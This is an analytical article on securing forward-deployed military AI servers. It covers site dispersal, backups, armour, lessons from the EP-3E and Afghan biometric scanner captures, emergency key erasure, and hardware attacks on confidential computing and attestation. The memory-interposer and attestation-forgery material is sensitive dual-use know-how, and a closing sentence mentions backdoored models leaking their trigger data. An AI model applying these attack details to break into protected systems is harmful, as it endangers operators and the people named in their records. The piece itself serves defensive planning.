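Dan Wright, Armada's chief executive, told The Washington Times that the United States should "stockpile AI in a box" at strategic locations around the world. Wright sells such boxes, but the economic argument for spreading out capacity holds up fairly well without his support. Stein, an investor who writes about refineries, power plants and data centres, argues that splitting capacity between several sites makes each one less attractive to attack and limits the loss when an attack succeeds.

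The table compares one DGX B300 with ten of the small servers. It assumes that an enemy has a 5% chance of destroying each site each month, that losses are independent, and that a separate site needs two guards on duty at all times, in three shifts.

| | One DGX B300 | Ten small servers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing everything in a month | 5% | Almost zero |
| Chance of losing at least one machine | 5% | 40% |
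| Average share of machines lost | 5% | 5% |
| Fuel per day | 160 litres | 170 litres |
| Guards, if every site is separate | 6 | 60 |
| Installations for 12 security fixes a year | 12 | 120 |

Dispersal reduces the average loss only if the enemy decides that small sites aren't worth a weapon. It makes a total loss much less likely, but individual machines are lost more often. The army therefore needs spares and has to accept that some servers will be struck or captured.

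The fuel use is almost equal, but the ten servers need ten deliveries. The sensible way to disperse the servers is to send each one to a base that already has guards, so that guarding it costs little extra. The work of patching is harder to avoid because each of the 120 installations needs someone on site. Automation can reduce that work, but an air-gapped base still needs a courier.

It is also optimistic to assume that losses are independent. The Gulf and Yandex strikes both disabled several sites within days, and an enemy who learns to recognise one type of container can look for others like it. Identical servers also share software flaws, which dispersal does not fix.

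A surviving server also needs room for the extra users. Serving two bases with ten users each from one machine would take about 125 GB of memory, 88 GB for the users' text and 37 GB for the model's weights. That exceeds one 96 GB card but fits on the small server's two cards. The link between the bases is a larger problem, because users can't reach the surviving server without it and jamming may have cut it. A spare computer on the same base, some distance from the first, may therefore be more useful than a better one 30 km away. Ten small servers also can't replace the DGX B300 if the army needs a model too large for any one of them, because radio links are far too slow to split a model between bases.

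### Keeping the copies in step

The weights are easy to protect because they rarely change and headquarters has the same file. The document index and the logs change every day, so if a base copies them elsewhere once a day, a strike at a random moment destroys 12 hours of work on average.

If staff add 2 GB of documents a day, sending them at 1 Mbit/s takes about 4.4 hours. Sending the log of a thousand typical exchanges, at 54 MB, takes about seven minutes. A base with a slow link can therefore send its log every hour and leave scanned documents for the night or for a courier. Copying more often reduces how much data the base could lose but produces more radio signals for an enemy to trace.

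The Galleon can send its data away while erasing them, but this is a poor substitute for copying them to another container beforehand. According to Wright, the container can warn of an approaching drone and trigger a counter-drone system. But a drone flying at 180 km/h and first seen 5 km away arrives in 100 seconds. In that time a 10 Mbit/s link carries 125 MB, enough for two days of logs but only a small part of the day's documents. The transfer can save the latest changes if the other container already has everything else.

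If an intruder deletes the index or a clerk adds a hostile document, a system that keeps every copy identical will spread the damage within minutes. The army therefore needs at least one older version that ordinary users can't change. It also needs to choose carefully where to store its copies, since the ones that survived in Bahrain's case were outside the region. Every extra copy gives an enemy another place to steal the data from, so a base should hold only the documents it needs.

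Yandex has now made backups the default and opened new zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. An army can easily make backups the default too, but keeping a container's location secret is harder when it needs regular fuel deliveries.

### Armour and burial

Protection works best against near misses, like the one in Bahrain. Earth-filled barriers around a shelter stop most fragments and some of the blast, and soldiers can build them without special materials. A net or steel cage a metre or two from the wall can catch a small drone or set off its charge early. Neither gives much protection against a direct hit from a drone with tens of kilograms of explosive. The bulletproof walls that Armada advertises would stop some fragments as well as bullets, but a bullet rating does not reliably indicate how a wall would withstand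 an explosion against it.

Armour is also heavy. Steel plate 10 mm thick weighs 78 kg per square metre. Covering the walls and roof of a 20-foot container takes about 59 square metres of plate, which weighs 4.6 tonnes, roughly twice as much as the empty container. The added weight makes the container harder to move, and moving it may protect it better than the plate does.

Burying the server protects it much better from fragments and hides it from cameras. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. But a shipping container carries its load on its corner posts, and its roof is thin steel. Half a metre of soil on the roof weighs about 12 tonnes, so engineers would have to build a frame to hold it. Digging also takes time and leaves fresh earth that a drone can see. Once buried, the server can no longer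 be moved quickly.

The generator needs large air ducts if it is buried with the server, and the antenna and the outside part of the cooling unit have to stay at the surface. A strike could therefore destroy this surface equipment and stop the service even if the buried server survived. Burial makes more sense for the backup disks, which are small, need no cooling while switched off and can be buried separately, far from the generator. Anyone who buries them also has to plan for a hurried retreat, because enemy soldiers could capture disks that survive a bombardment.

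## Equipment that fell into enemy or private hands

Troops who retreat in a hurry may leave behind a server that still works. None of the accounts cited here describes the capture of a server running a language model, so the evidence comes from older equipment. In 2001 a US spy plane carrying secret computers landed in China. In 2021 the Taliban seized American fingerprint and iris scanners, and German researchers then bought similar ones at online auctions.

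### The spy plane on Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, a plane that intercepts radio and radar signals. The EP-3E dropped thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, with all 24 crew members unhurt. The Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) then investigated what China had gained. The Intercept made their secret findings public in *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China in 2001* (2017).

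*10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment* (EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team, 2001) concluded that the crew had enough time to throw every sensitive item out of the plane. By its timeline, the plane landed 29 minutes after the collision, and the commander ordered the crew off about 26 minutes later. The crew spent the first several minutes preparing to bail out before they began destroying sensitive material. They stopped when they strapped in for the landing, and on the ground they did little more than tear up paper and tape.

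| Item | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper keys and codebooks | Threw out about 95% and tore up the rest by hand | China could probably piece the torn keys together |
| 16 encryption devices left aboard | Zeroized them | Nobody could recover the keys |
| Three laptops with radar data | Hit them with an axe and threw two out | The disk of the third probably survived |
| Portable computer for processing signals | Threw it on the floor | China got all the data |
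| Laptop with signal analysis software | Stowed it in the galley, undamaged | China got all the data |
| Supervisor's laptop | Hit it with an axe | China may have recovered some data |

The axe was a dull hatchet about 40 cm long, and the plane carried no shredder. Someone used a metal box of keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time gathering up the contents. They battered the screens and controls, which were easy to reach, but left the more important processors intact. Testers later threw the same type of portable computer on the floor and stamped on similar laptops. None of the machines was damaged enough to rule out data recovery.

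The team named poor training as the main cause. Only one crew member had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, 15 had learned the procedure without practising it, and eight had no training. The squadron's written plan was on board, but nobody opened it.

Poor communication made this worse. Nobody told the officer responsible for the intercepted communications that the pilot had decided to land. The officer expected the plane to ditch in the sea and had the secret papers packed into a cabinet, which the squadron's plan allowed in deep water because the material would sink with the plane. The officer who should have directed the destruction was using the axe, so nobody had an overall view, and the commander left the plane believing the destruction was finished.

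CBS News reported that a separate Navy inquiry found no fault with the crew but recommended regular destruction drills. The assessment team also blamed the commands that had sent the crew out untrained, so the two inquiries conflict less than they first appear to.

China's use of the material is less certain than what it received. The disks of the portable computer and the analysis laptop came back shattered. The crew hadn't touched the laptop's disk, and the tests suggested they couldn't have broken the other one. The team inferred that Chinese technicians had copied both disks and then destroyed them, which is plausible but not proven. The team rated the damage as medium for tactical signals intelligence and low for American signals intelligence overall, even assuming China made full use of everything. By July 2001 the NSA had seen no resulting change in Chinese communications, though three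 months is a short time to judge.

The encryption equipment withstood capture much better than the computers because its designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture it. Its secrecy depended on keys that normally changed every day. The NSA replaced nearly all the exposed keys within 15 hours of the landing, but the exception, a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users, took until 12 April. The only plan for protecting the signals intelligence computers was for somebody to destroy them in time.

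### The scanners left in Afghanistan, 2021

The Taliban seized American biometric scanners during their offensive in August 2021, according to one serving official and three former military personnel who spoke to The Intercept (2021). The scanners, called HIIDE, hold fingerprints, iris scans and biographical details. Soldiers had used them to look for insurgents and to identify Afghans who worked for the coalition. It was unclear how much data the Taliban had obtained.

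Two US military personnel said in Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* that each scanner could store at least several thousand profiles, including which US agency a person worked for. A former Afghan commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained him for 12 days in November 2021 and scanned him with a HIIDE, which he recognised from his own training. They found no match and let him go. His account is fairly good evidence that the Taliban were using a scanner, but it doesn't show that they were searching American records.

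It now looks unlikely that the scanners gave access to the Pentagon's central database, which was the larger fear. That database held records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases* summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which found that the scanners gave only limited access and that most of the data was on secure remote servers. MIT Technology Review considered the Afghan government's payroll database for soldiers and police a bigger danger. The evidence on that danger conflicts, because a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that the ministries lost access to the payroll database a week before Kabul fell, and staff believed that the Americans had removed the servers.

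Some of the worst reports can't be tied to the captured scanners. Local journalists wrote in 2016 and 2017, years before the withdrawal, that the Taliban were scanning bus passengers and killing members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that the source of the Taliban's data is unclear.

Encryption was the control that most clearly failed. HIIDE had none, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023). The Pentagon had ordered its staff in 2007 to encrypt unreleased data on mobile devices, but its biometrics policy never specified whether a scanner counted as one. (The inspector general also wrote that HIIDE left service in 2015, while Human Rights Watch's sources described it as in use in 2021. Old scanners may have stayed in storage or with Afghan forces.)

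The withdrawal procedure probably failed too. The DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2021) collected findings from nine earlier reports about poor record-keeping and equipment that still contained sensitive data. It was meant to help with the withdrawal but came out on 13 August, two days before the Taliban took Kabul.

The newer scanners kept less data on board because they had better connections, so a captor would get less from them. But a forward AI server has to keep all its documents on board to work without a link, so a captor could get all of them at once.

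### The scanners sold online, 2022

The news from Afghanistan led members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, to look for the same equipment at online auctions. They bought four SEEK II scanners and two HIIDEs. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022) reports that none of the storage was encrypted and that a well-documented standard password was enough to get in. One device held names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly Afghans and Iraqis. It was last used between Kabul and Kandahar in mid-2012. TechSpot reported that the researchers paid $68 for it and that the records were on its memory card.

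The club notified the manufacturer, the Pentagon and the German army. The German army acknowledged the message, the Pentagon referred the club to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later, the researchers were able to buy another device. According to Gizmodo, a Pentagon spokesman later said the department could not confirm that the data was genuine, and asked for the device back. The researchers reasonably warned that the records could get people killed, but it is not known whether anyone hostile ever bought such a device.

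Army personnel told the DoD Inspector General that most SEEK II scanners have encryption and that the 2015 version doesn't. But the device with the 2,632 records was already in use in 2012. Either the Army's description was wrong, or the device could encrypt its data and nobody had turned encryption on. An army that buys a server with encrypted disks should therefore check that encryption is on in the machine it sends forward.

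The disposal process also failed. Pentagon rules require units to overwrite, demagnetise or destroy a hard drive before it leaves the department's control. But units didn't have to prove they had wiped a scanner before giving it to the agency that disposes of surplus equipment, and the agency told the inspector general it had neither the authority nor the expertise to check. The club's account doesn't trace how its scanners reached the auction site, but this gap is a likely explanation. The inspector general recommended encryption standards, compulsory wiping and a record of each wipe. *Biometric Program and DoD Biometric Data Management* (Zavada, 2026) has since announced new Army rules on protecting biometric data, in force from 21 July 2026.

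Disposal is easy to neglect even in peacetime. Auditors estimated that the US border agency had no record of wiping about 82% of the 24,465 phones and tablets it had retired, according to Biometric Update's *CBP fails to protect data on tens of thousands of mobile devices*. Those devices may have been wiped, but without records nobody can be sure.

At a forward base, the items most likely to be overlooked are small, such as a replaced disk, an old tablet or the portable drive from last month's update. A failed disk may be too broken to wipe but still readable in a laboratory. The base should record every disk by serial number, and a second person should sign when someone wipes or destroys one. Encrypting each disk before its first use makes a mistake much less harmful.

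### How far the comparison goes

The EP-3E had 24 people on board who could throw material into the ocean, and the Chinese soldiers who surrounded the plane never aimed their weapons at them. A forward base may have only one or two administrators, who could be under fire and have nowhere to throw a disk. However, the base's data can be easier to destroy. Much of the plane's secret material was on paper or tape, while nearly everything in a server shelter can be on encrypted disks, which all become unreadable when the key is gone.

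The assessment team rated the loss of the analysis laptop as medium partly because its tutorials and help files would let China build on the software. If enemy soldiers took a forward AI server while it was running and unlocked, they could ask its language model about the base's plans in their own language. The crew's first aim is therefore to keep anyone from capturing the server in that state.

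### Five minutes, in the dark, without power

If the generator has stopped and enemy soldiers are five minutes away, there isn't enough time to overwrite the disks. Overwriting a 4 TB disk at 2 GB a second takes 33 minutes, which is longer than the EP-3E stayed in the air after the collision. A 15-minute battery would run out less than halfway through. Overwriting can also miss the spare areas on flash disks.

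Erasing the encryption key takes less than a second and, if the encryption withstands attack in a laboratory, has the same effect as destroying every document on the disks. The device that holds the key needs its own small battery so it can erase the key when the server has no power. The erase switch should have a cover to prevent accidental use and a shape that a soldier can find by touch. Alternatively, the key can be stored only on a removable token, which a soldier pulls out and crushes. The server must then shut down completely, because a running machine keeps a working copy of the key in memory.

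The procedure also has to be short. If a frightened soldier gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step procedure succeeds only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for two steps. Every soldier on shift should be able to do it, since the administrator may be wounded or asleep.

Soldiers will hesitate to erase the disk key if doing so means losing the server for good, so headquarters should keep a copy. A disk key is typically 32 bytes, so after a false alarm headquarters can send it back in seconds, even over slow military radio. This works only if the base still has a radio key to protect the message. Otherwise the copy has to come by courier, and the base may be without its server for days, which is still a much smaller loss than giving the enemy the documents.

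With more warning, the base can destroy material in two phases, as US Air Force RC-135 reconnaissance crews did when the assessment team visited them. The crews first destroyed material they could do without, such as backup disks and used tapes, and then overwrote the disks in use and zeroized the encryption equipment. The base could likewise shred old papers and destroy spare drives while the server is still in use.

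### What to destroy first

This order is for the second phase, or for a raid without warning. It starts with whatever protects the most data for the least work.

| Order | What to destroy | Why | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk keys, including spare tokens and written recovery codes | The documents, logs and adapters all become unreadable at once | Cut the power and carry the tokens away |
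| 2 | Keys for the radios and the link to headquarters | A captor could read messages or pose as the base | Headquarters cancels them |
| 3 | Papers, unencrypted drives and signed-in tablets | Erasing the disk keys doesn't protect them | Take the most sensitive ones along |
| 4 | Disks with the document index and logs | The encryption may have a flaw, or someone may have copied the key | Leave them locked |
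| 5 | Disks with adapters and retrained weights | They may reveal parts of secret training documents | Leave them locked |
| 6 | Open weights and processors | The weights are public, and the processors are commercial products | Leave them |

The base has to report the loss before it erases its last radio key. The EP-3E's crew disabled their secure radios early and had no contact with their own side until after landing. One prearranged code word is enough to tell headquarters to start cancelling keys.

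One person should call out the list and check each item, but not help with the smashing. Someone in that role might have found the undamaged laptop in the EP-3E's galley. The soldiers should practise at night, in gloves and with the lights off, and sometimes with a second emergency such as a fire. A spare key device lets them practise without locking the real server.

Much of the protection comes from keeping material the base doesn't need off the base. The EP-3E was flying along the Chinese coast, but it carried notes on Russia, North Korea, India and the Persian Gulf, as well as nearly a month of keys that it didn't need yet. Nobody had a full list of the files on its computers, so investigators had to rely partly on the crew's memory. Headquarters should keep an exact list of the documents in a forward AI server's index and remove those that the base no longer needs.

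The list matters most for documents that name people. An attack order is usually worthless to the enemy after a week, but an interpreter or informant can be in danger for decades and cannot change their fingerprints. If the server is lost, headquarters can use the list to identify and warn those people, even before anyone knows whether the enemy has read the disks.

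## What a captor can read from an encrypted server

Whether the enemy can read the data on a captured server depends more on whether the server was running when captured than on the strength of its encryption. A server needs the key to work on encrypted documents, so the key is inside it whenever it is in use.

### Off, locked or unlocked

Disk encryption scrambles everything on a disk with a key that is usually 256 bits long. Nobody can guess such a key, because trying half the possibilities would take more than 10^51 years even at a billion billion guesses a second. A captor will instead look for a copy of the key or try to guess the password that unlocks it. At a million guesses a second, a computer could try all of the roughly 209 billion passwords made of eight random lower-case letters in less than three days. Trying every password made of six random words from a list of 7,776 would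 take billions of years at the same rate.

Many servers also have a security chip, a small separate processor that stores the disk key. It releases the key only if the server starts with the expected software, and it stops responding after too many wrong PINs, so even a short one is fairly safe. A good laboratory may still get the key out of some chips.

In the table, "locked" means the server's programs are running but the captor has no login. "Unlocked" means a tablet or the administrator's screen is still signed in.

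| State | Where the disk key is | Disk encryption | Security chip | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | On a token, in the chip, or behind someone's password | Protects everything on the disks | Guards the key, unless it releases it at every start | Has nothing to protect |
| Running and locked | In memory | No help against someone who can read memory | No help, because it has already released the key | Makes memory harder to read |
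| Running and unlocked | In memory | No help | No help | No help, because the captor can simply ask questions |

Ordinary memory loses its contents within seconds of a power cut, or minutes in severe cold. A captor who knows this will try to keep the server running while moving it. The backup battery that keeps the server on during short power cuts would help the captor do this, so the crew's emergency switch has to disconnect the battery as well as the generator.

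Confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory while the processor uses it, is the only one of these protections designed for a running machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends it to graphics processors. The protection covers the model's weights, users' questions, the numbers the model stores for each token, the answers and the links between processors. The graphics processor releases its session keys only after attestation, a hardware-rooted cryptographic proof of which software the machine is running. This helps against a dishonest administrator, but a captor can open the case and reach the wires between the processor and its memory.

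### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

The processor scrambles each block of memory using a secret key and the block's address. If P is the block's contents, A its address and K the key, the scrambled block is

C = E(K, A, P)

The formula doesn't depend on time, so if the server writes "approved" to the same address today and tomorrow, C is the same both days. Someone watching the wires can learn to recognise it without knowing K. The processor also can't tell a current block from an old one, because the old one still decrypts correctly.

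Intel's earlier design for personal computers varied the scrambling with every write (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave this up for servers to increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Several teams have exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, joint work with the University of Birmingham, in September 2025. At about the same time, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap, which SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* summarises. Chuang and colleagues, from the same two universities, published TEE.fail in October. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published the main successor, *DDRop*, in September 2026.

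| Attack | Cost of equipment | Affected processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Third-generation Intel Xeon, and AMD server processors | Access to protected memory, for reading and changing it |
| WireTap | Second-hand electronics, no price given | Third-generation Intel Xeon | The machine's attestation key, within 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD one |
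| DDRop | $159 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the current type of memory | Protected data and forged attestation, both on Intel's TDX |

Before TEE.fail, the usual estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. An army could already afford that, so the lower price matters mainly because a contractor or an informer can now own an interposer and carry it in a pocket. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes but also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. Compromising the kernel is a real obstacle in a guarded data centre, but a much smaller one for a captor, who can install any system software and spend months doing it.

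DDRop makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor keeps using old data. On Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a real one), De Meulemeester and colleagues switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, and the victim saw no sign of tampering. This result holds only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The optional stronger mode would have blocked it, but the researchers could still forge attestation for a virtual machine of their own.

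Intel and AMD do not regard these attacks as defects they should fix. Intel (2025) acknowledged that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against changed or replayed data when the attacker has physical access, and it declined to issue a CVE number for Battering RAM or WireTap. Intel took the same position on the newer processors in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD ruled out any mitigation in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because physical attacks fall outside its threat model, the attacks a product is meant to resist. It said the same of attacks like Battering RAM in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

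This position is defensible for companies whose customers mostly have guards and locked racks. A repair would also need new hardware, since Intel has indicated that an update can't change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. But capture is one of the main dangers at a forward base, and an army should believe the chip makers when they say they did not design the product to withstand it. According to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026), AMD is building tamper protection into the silicon of some chips, though these appear to be its programmable Versal chips and not its server processors.

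### The restart problem

Raiders who seize a running server normally have to switch it off to remove a memory module and add an interposer, and switching it off clears the keys from memory. They then have to get the server to start again and receive its disk key.

If the security chip releases the disk key at every start, the server can recover from a power cut without help, but it will also start for a captor who supplies electricity. The chip checks that nobody has changed the software, which the captor does not need to do. Once the server reaches its login screen, its disks are unlocked and all its keys are in memory. The captor can then exploit any flaw in the serving software that the base had not yet patched, with no defenders watching.

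A server that needs a person with the key to restart it is safe in the same situation, but it stays down after every power cut until that person arrives. If a base has 100 short cuts a year, nobody with the key is nearby for half of them, and fetching someone takes two hours, the troops lose the model for 100 hours a year. A 15-minute battery that keeps the server running through 90 of the 100 cuts reduces the loss to about ten hours. The battery therefore also improves security, because it makes requiring a person with the key tolerable.

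Several other arrangements try to get the best of both:

| Arrangement | Restarts without a person | Works without an outside link | What a captor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chip alone | Yes | Yes | The server and some electricity |
| Removable token | No | Yes | The server and the token |
| Split key, any two of three soldiers | No | Yes | Two of the three shares |
| Split key, half in the chip and half in a box elsewhere on the base | Yes | Yes | The server and the box |
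| Remote release by headquarters | Yes | No | A way to deceive headquarters |

**Split keys** use the geometry of a straight line. Suppose the disk key is 7. The army picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The first soldier gets the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point fits every possible key equally well, so a captor with one share learns nothing about the key. Real systems use numbers as long as the disk key and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime.

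If each soldier is on hand 80% of the time, at least two of the three are available 90% of the time, so the base can restart its server more often than if one soldier had the whole key. If each share has a 30% chance of capture, the enemy has only a 22% chance of getting at least two. Both figures hold only if the soldiers' movements are independent. Soldiers who sleep in the same shelter may well be captured together, and the enemy can force a prisoner to give up a PIN.

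A key box lets the server restart by itself as long as it stays on the base. The box is a small computer, in another vehicle or buried 100 metres away, that sends the server the missing half of its key over a cable. Raiders who carry off the server have only half the key. If they hold the whole base and trace the cable to the box, they have both halves, so the box needs its own battery and erase switch.

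**Remote release** gives the best protection against capture. Headquarters keeps the key, checks an attestation from the server and sends the key if the attestation passes. Captured staff can't reveal the key, and headquarters can refuse to send it once it knows the base has fallen. The exchange needs little bandwidth, since five kilobytes of attestation evidence takes about 17 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second. But jamming is likely to coincide with the strike that cuts the power, and the server would then stay down when the staff needed it most.

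For most forward bases, the key box is the best default, with remote release as a second option when there is a link. The shift leader can carry a token in case the box breaks, but this gives the enemy another way in. People also tend to leave tokens plugged into the server, which removes their protection.

Each server also needs its own key. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network in which every machine shared one master key. Compromising one machine gave them the key to the whole network's private data. An army that used the same disk key in 50 shelters to simplify its logistics would run the same risk.

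### How attestation works, and how it fails

When a server starts, each program computes a fingerprint of the next one before handing over to it, and the hardware mixes that fingerprint into a running total:

R(new) = H(R(old), fingerprint)

H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short number and that nobody can reverse. A change to any one program changes the final R. Headquarters sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it together with R, so a captor can't reuse an old reply. Headquarters then compares R with the value it recorded at the depot.

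An attestation report can be trusted only if its signing key is secret, and WireTap and TEE.fail both extracted that key. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign any report they liked, and they passed off an unprotected computer as a secure one. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. If headquarters released disk keys to any server with a valid report, a captor with such a signing key might be able to forge one and obtain the rest of the base's secrets.

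Two results from 2026 need no interposer. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP in which someone who controls the host's software can read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went further on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, which the processor derives from a secret root S. In simplified form, the seed for version v is

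k(v) = H applied 255 − v times to S

Each firmware version can compute the seeds of older versions by applying H again, but not those of newer ones, so breaking old firmware shouldn't give an attacker anything that works on newer firmware. However, Shen and Qin extracted S itself using only software, and from S they could compute the seed for every version. An army that still uses these processors therefore can't trust a report that the firmware is up to date. The attack involves replacing the firmware, which an intruder can do through the management controller. This is another reason to give that controller its own cable.

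Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the machine replying is the one that was checked. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying the proof to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine after the check, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). On a base, a tablet might verify the real server and then send a user's questions to an impostor.

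As a remedy, Sakurai proposes that the owner sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. A verifier then checks that the processor is genuine and belongs to the army. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, and the owner can cancel a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Chuang and colleagues likewise suggest accepting only listed processors. Certificates suit a forward AI server because headquarters could cancel one as soon as it learned of a capture, and even a perfectly forged report from that processor would then fail. They don't help if headquarters doesn't know that anyone has touched the machine, a case Sakurai explicitly leaves out.

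### A server that comes back

Militiamen might hold a truck at a checkpoint for 20 minutes and then let it through with the server still on board, or a contractor might spend 15 minutes alone in the shelter. The server works normally afterwards, so nobody reports a loss.

The visitor could not have read the encrypted disks, but could have copied them and fitted an interposer. Battering RAM, the attack described by De Meulemeester and colleagues, requires only one brief visit and then runs entirely in software. KU Leuven warns that it may leave no trace. When the administrator next unlocks the disks, the server puts their keys in memory, where the attacker could get at them through the interposer.

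| What the visitor did | Would attestation detect it? |
|---|---|
| Changed the operating system or the serving software | Yes, if the signing key is still secret |
| Installed an older, vulnerable version | Usually, but not reliably on EPYC Milan |
| Added an interposer to the memory | No, because all the software is the same |
| Copied the encrypted disks | No |
| Replaced the weights | Only if the server includes them in the fingerprints |
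| Added a hostile document to the index | Normally no, because the index changes every day |

Research on attesting the models themselves has the same gap. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to prove properties of large generative models but excludes memory interposers and swapped graphics processors from its scope.

Besides physical access, the attack requires control of the host's software. Stolen data is also hard to get off an air-gapped base, so someone may have to come back for it. A spy with regular access to the shelter is therefore a more plausible attacker than a militiaman at a checkpoint.

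Looking inside the case works better against an interposer than cryptography does. An interposer is a visible extra board, and a soldier with photographs from the depot can find it in minutes. Numbered seals show whether anyone has opened the case, and so does glitter varnish over the screws, because nobody can reproduce its pattern. A switch that erases the disk key when the case opens gives stronger protection, but the administrator has to disable it for every repair. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit as one way to plant an interposer, so the base should inspect a new server before it first unlocks the disks.

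If the seals are broken, the base should move its work to a spare machine, encrypt the data again with a new key, and then destroy every copy of the old key. Whoever broke them may have copied the disks, and the old key would still decrypt that copy years later.

### When to erase

Zeroization, the deliberate rapid erasure of keys or data, works best on the disk key, because overwriting whole disks takes too long during a raid. The crew has to erase every copy of the key on the base. A flash disk may keep an old copy of the key even after the server overwrites it, so the key should be kept in a chip that guarantees erasure.

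Deciding when to erase the server is harder. An automatic system could monitor for cut cables, opened doors or approaching drones and erase the server without waiting for a frightened soldier to do it. Suppose it detects 95% of real raids, raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, and a raid comes once in 1,000 days. Over 1,000 days, it would erase the server about ten times by mistake and about once because of a real raid.

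Whether ten false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one destroys. If headquarters has a copy of the key and a working link, a false alarm interrupts work only for a restart, perhaps 15 minutes. If the system destroys the disks' contents, the base loses everything written since the last backup and has to receive the whole model again, which can take days over a slow link. It makes sense to keep open weights on a separate disk that nobody erases, and to let automatic alarms erase only keys that headquarters can replace. A person should approve any action that can't be reversed.

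The Washington Times calls the self-erasure of Armada's Galleon a "full destructive 'wipe'", which is the reporter's phrase, not a quotation from Armada. The article gives no method, duration or test result. Erasing the encryption keys could be nearly instant, but "full destructive" suggests that the container overwrites its disks, which would be slow and would need power throughout. The Galleon is also meant to send its data to another container during the wipe. The data must stay readable until they are sent, so waiting for the transfer leaves the keys exposed for longer.

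A buyer should ask whether the wipe works on battery power alone, how a soldier can confirm that it finished, and who can start it. If headquarters can wipe containers remotely, an intruder who gets into its management system could use the same command to disable every container in the network in one night. A remote wipe order should require two people's signatures, and the base should be able to refuse it.

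An army can also have the server erase its key when nobody confirms for, say, 12 hours that the base is still in friendly hands. This covers cases where the whole crew is dead or captured. But during a long battle, the crew may be too busy to confirm, and the server would then erase the key while they still hold the base. It should therefore give a loud warning an hour or two before the deadline.

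### What the contents are worth

If the encryption fails, some of what the captor gets was public to begin with:

| Item | Public already? | What the enemy gains | What the army can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Yes | Nothing new | Nothing needed |
| Processors | Yes, as products | Computing power, and attestation keys that a laboratory might extract | Cancel the processors' certificates |
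| Adapters and retrained weights | No | A copy of the army's own model, and perhaps pieces of its training documents | Retrain, and replace the adapter on every server that uses it |
| Document index | No | Orders, maps and intelligence reports in full | Change the plans, and warn the people named |
| Logs | No | What the staff asked, and what it did not know | Very little |
| Standing instructions to the model | No | The rules the model follows and the programs it can operate | Rewrite them |
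| Keys for radios and headquarters | No | A chance to read messages or pose as the base | Cancel them, within hours |

Keys are the most dangerous item on the first day, but they are also the easiest to replace. Logs are the least dangerous that day, but their loss is the hardest to undo. An army can cancel a key and move an attack, but it can't take back two months of records showing that its officers kept asking about one river crossing. At a thousand exchanges a day, those records would contain 60,000 questions, and the captor has a language model at hand to sort them. Deleting or moving old logs every week is a simple protection, as long as headquarters first gets a copy for its own investigations.

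**Recovering training text.** Adapters are the hardest to value, because nobody can say exactly what a model remembers. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 repeated its training text word for word. Some contained names and telephone numbers, and some of the repeated text had appeared in only one training document. They extracted the text just by querying the model. Microsoft's backdoor scanner works partly because tampered models repeat the data used to create the backdoor, which suggests that data from later training can leak in the same way.

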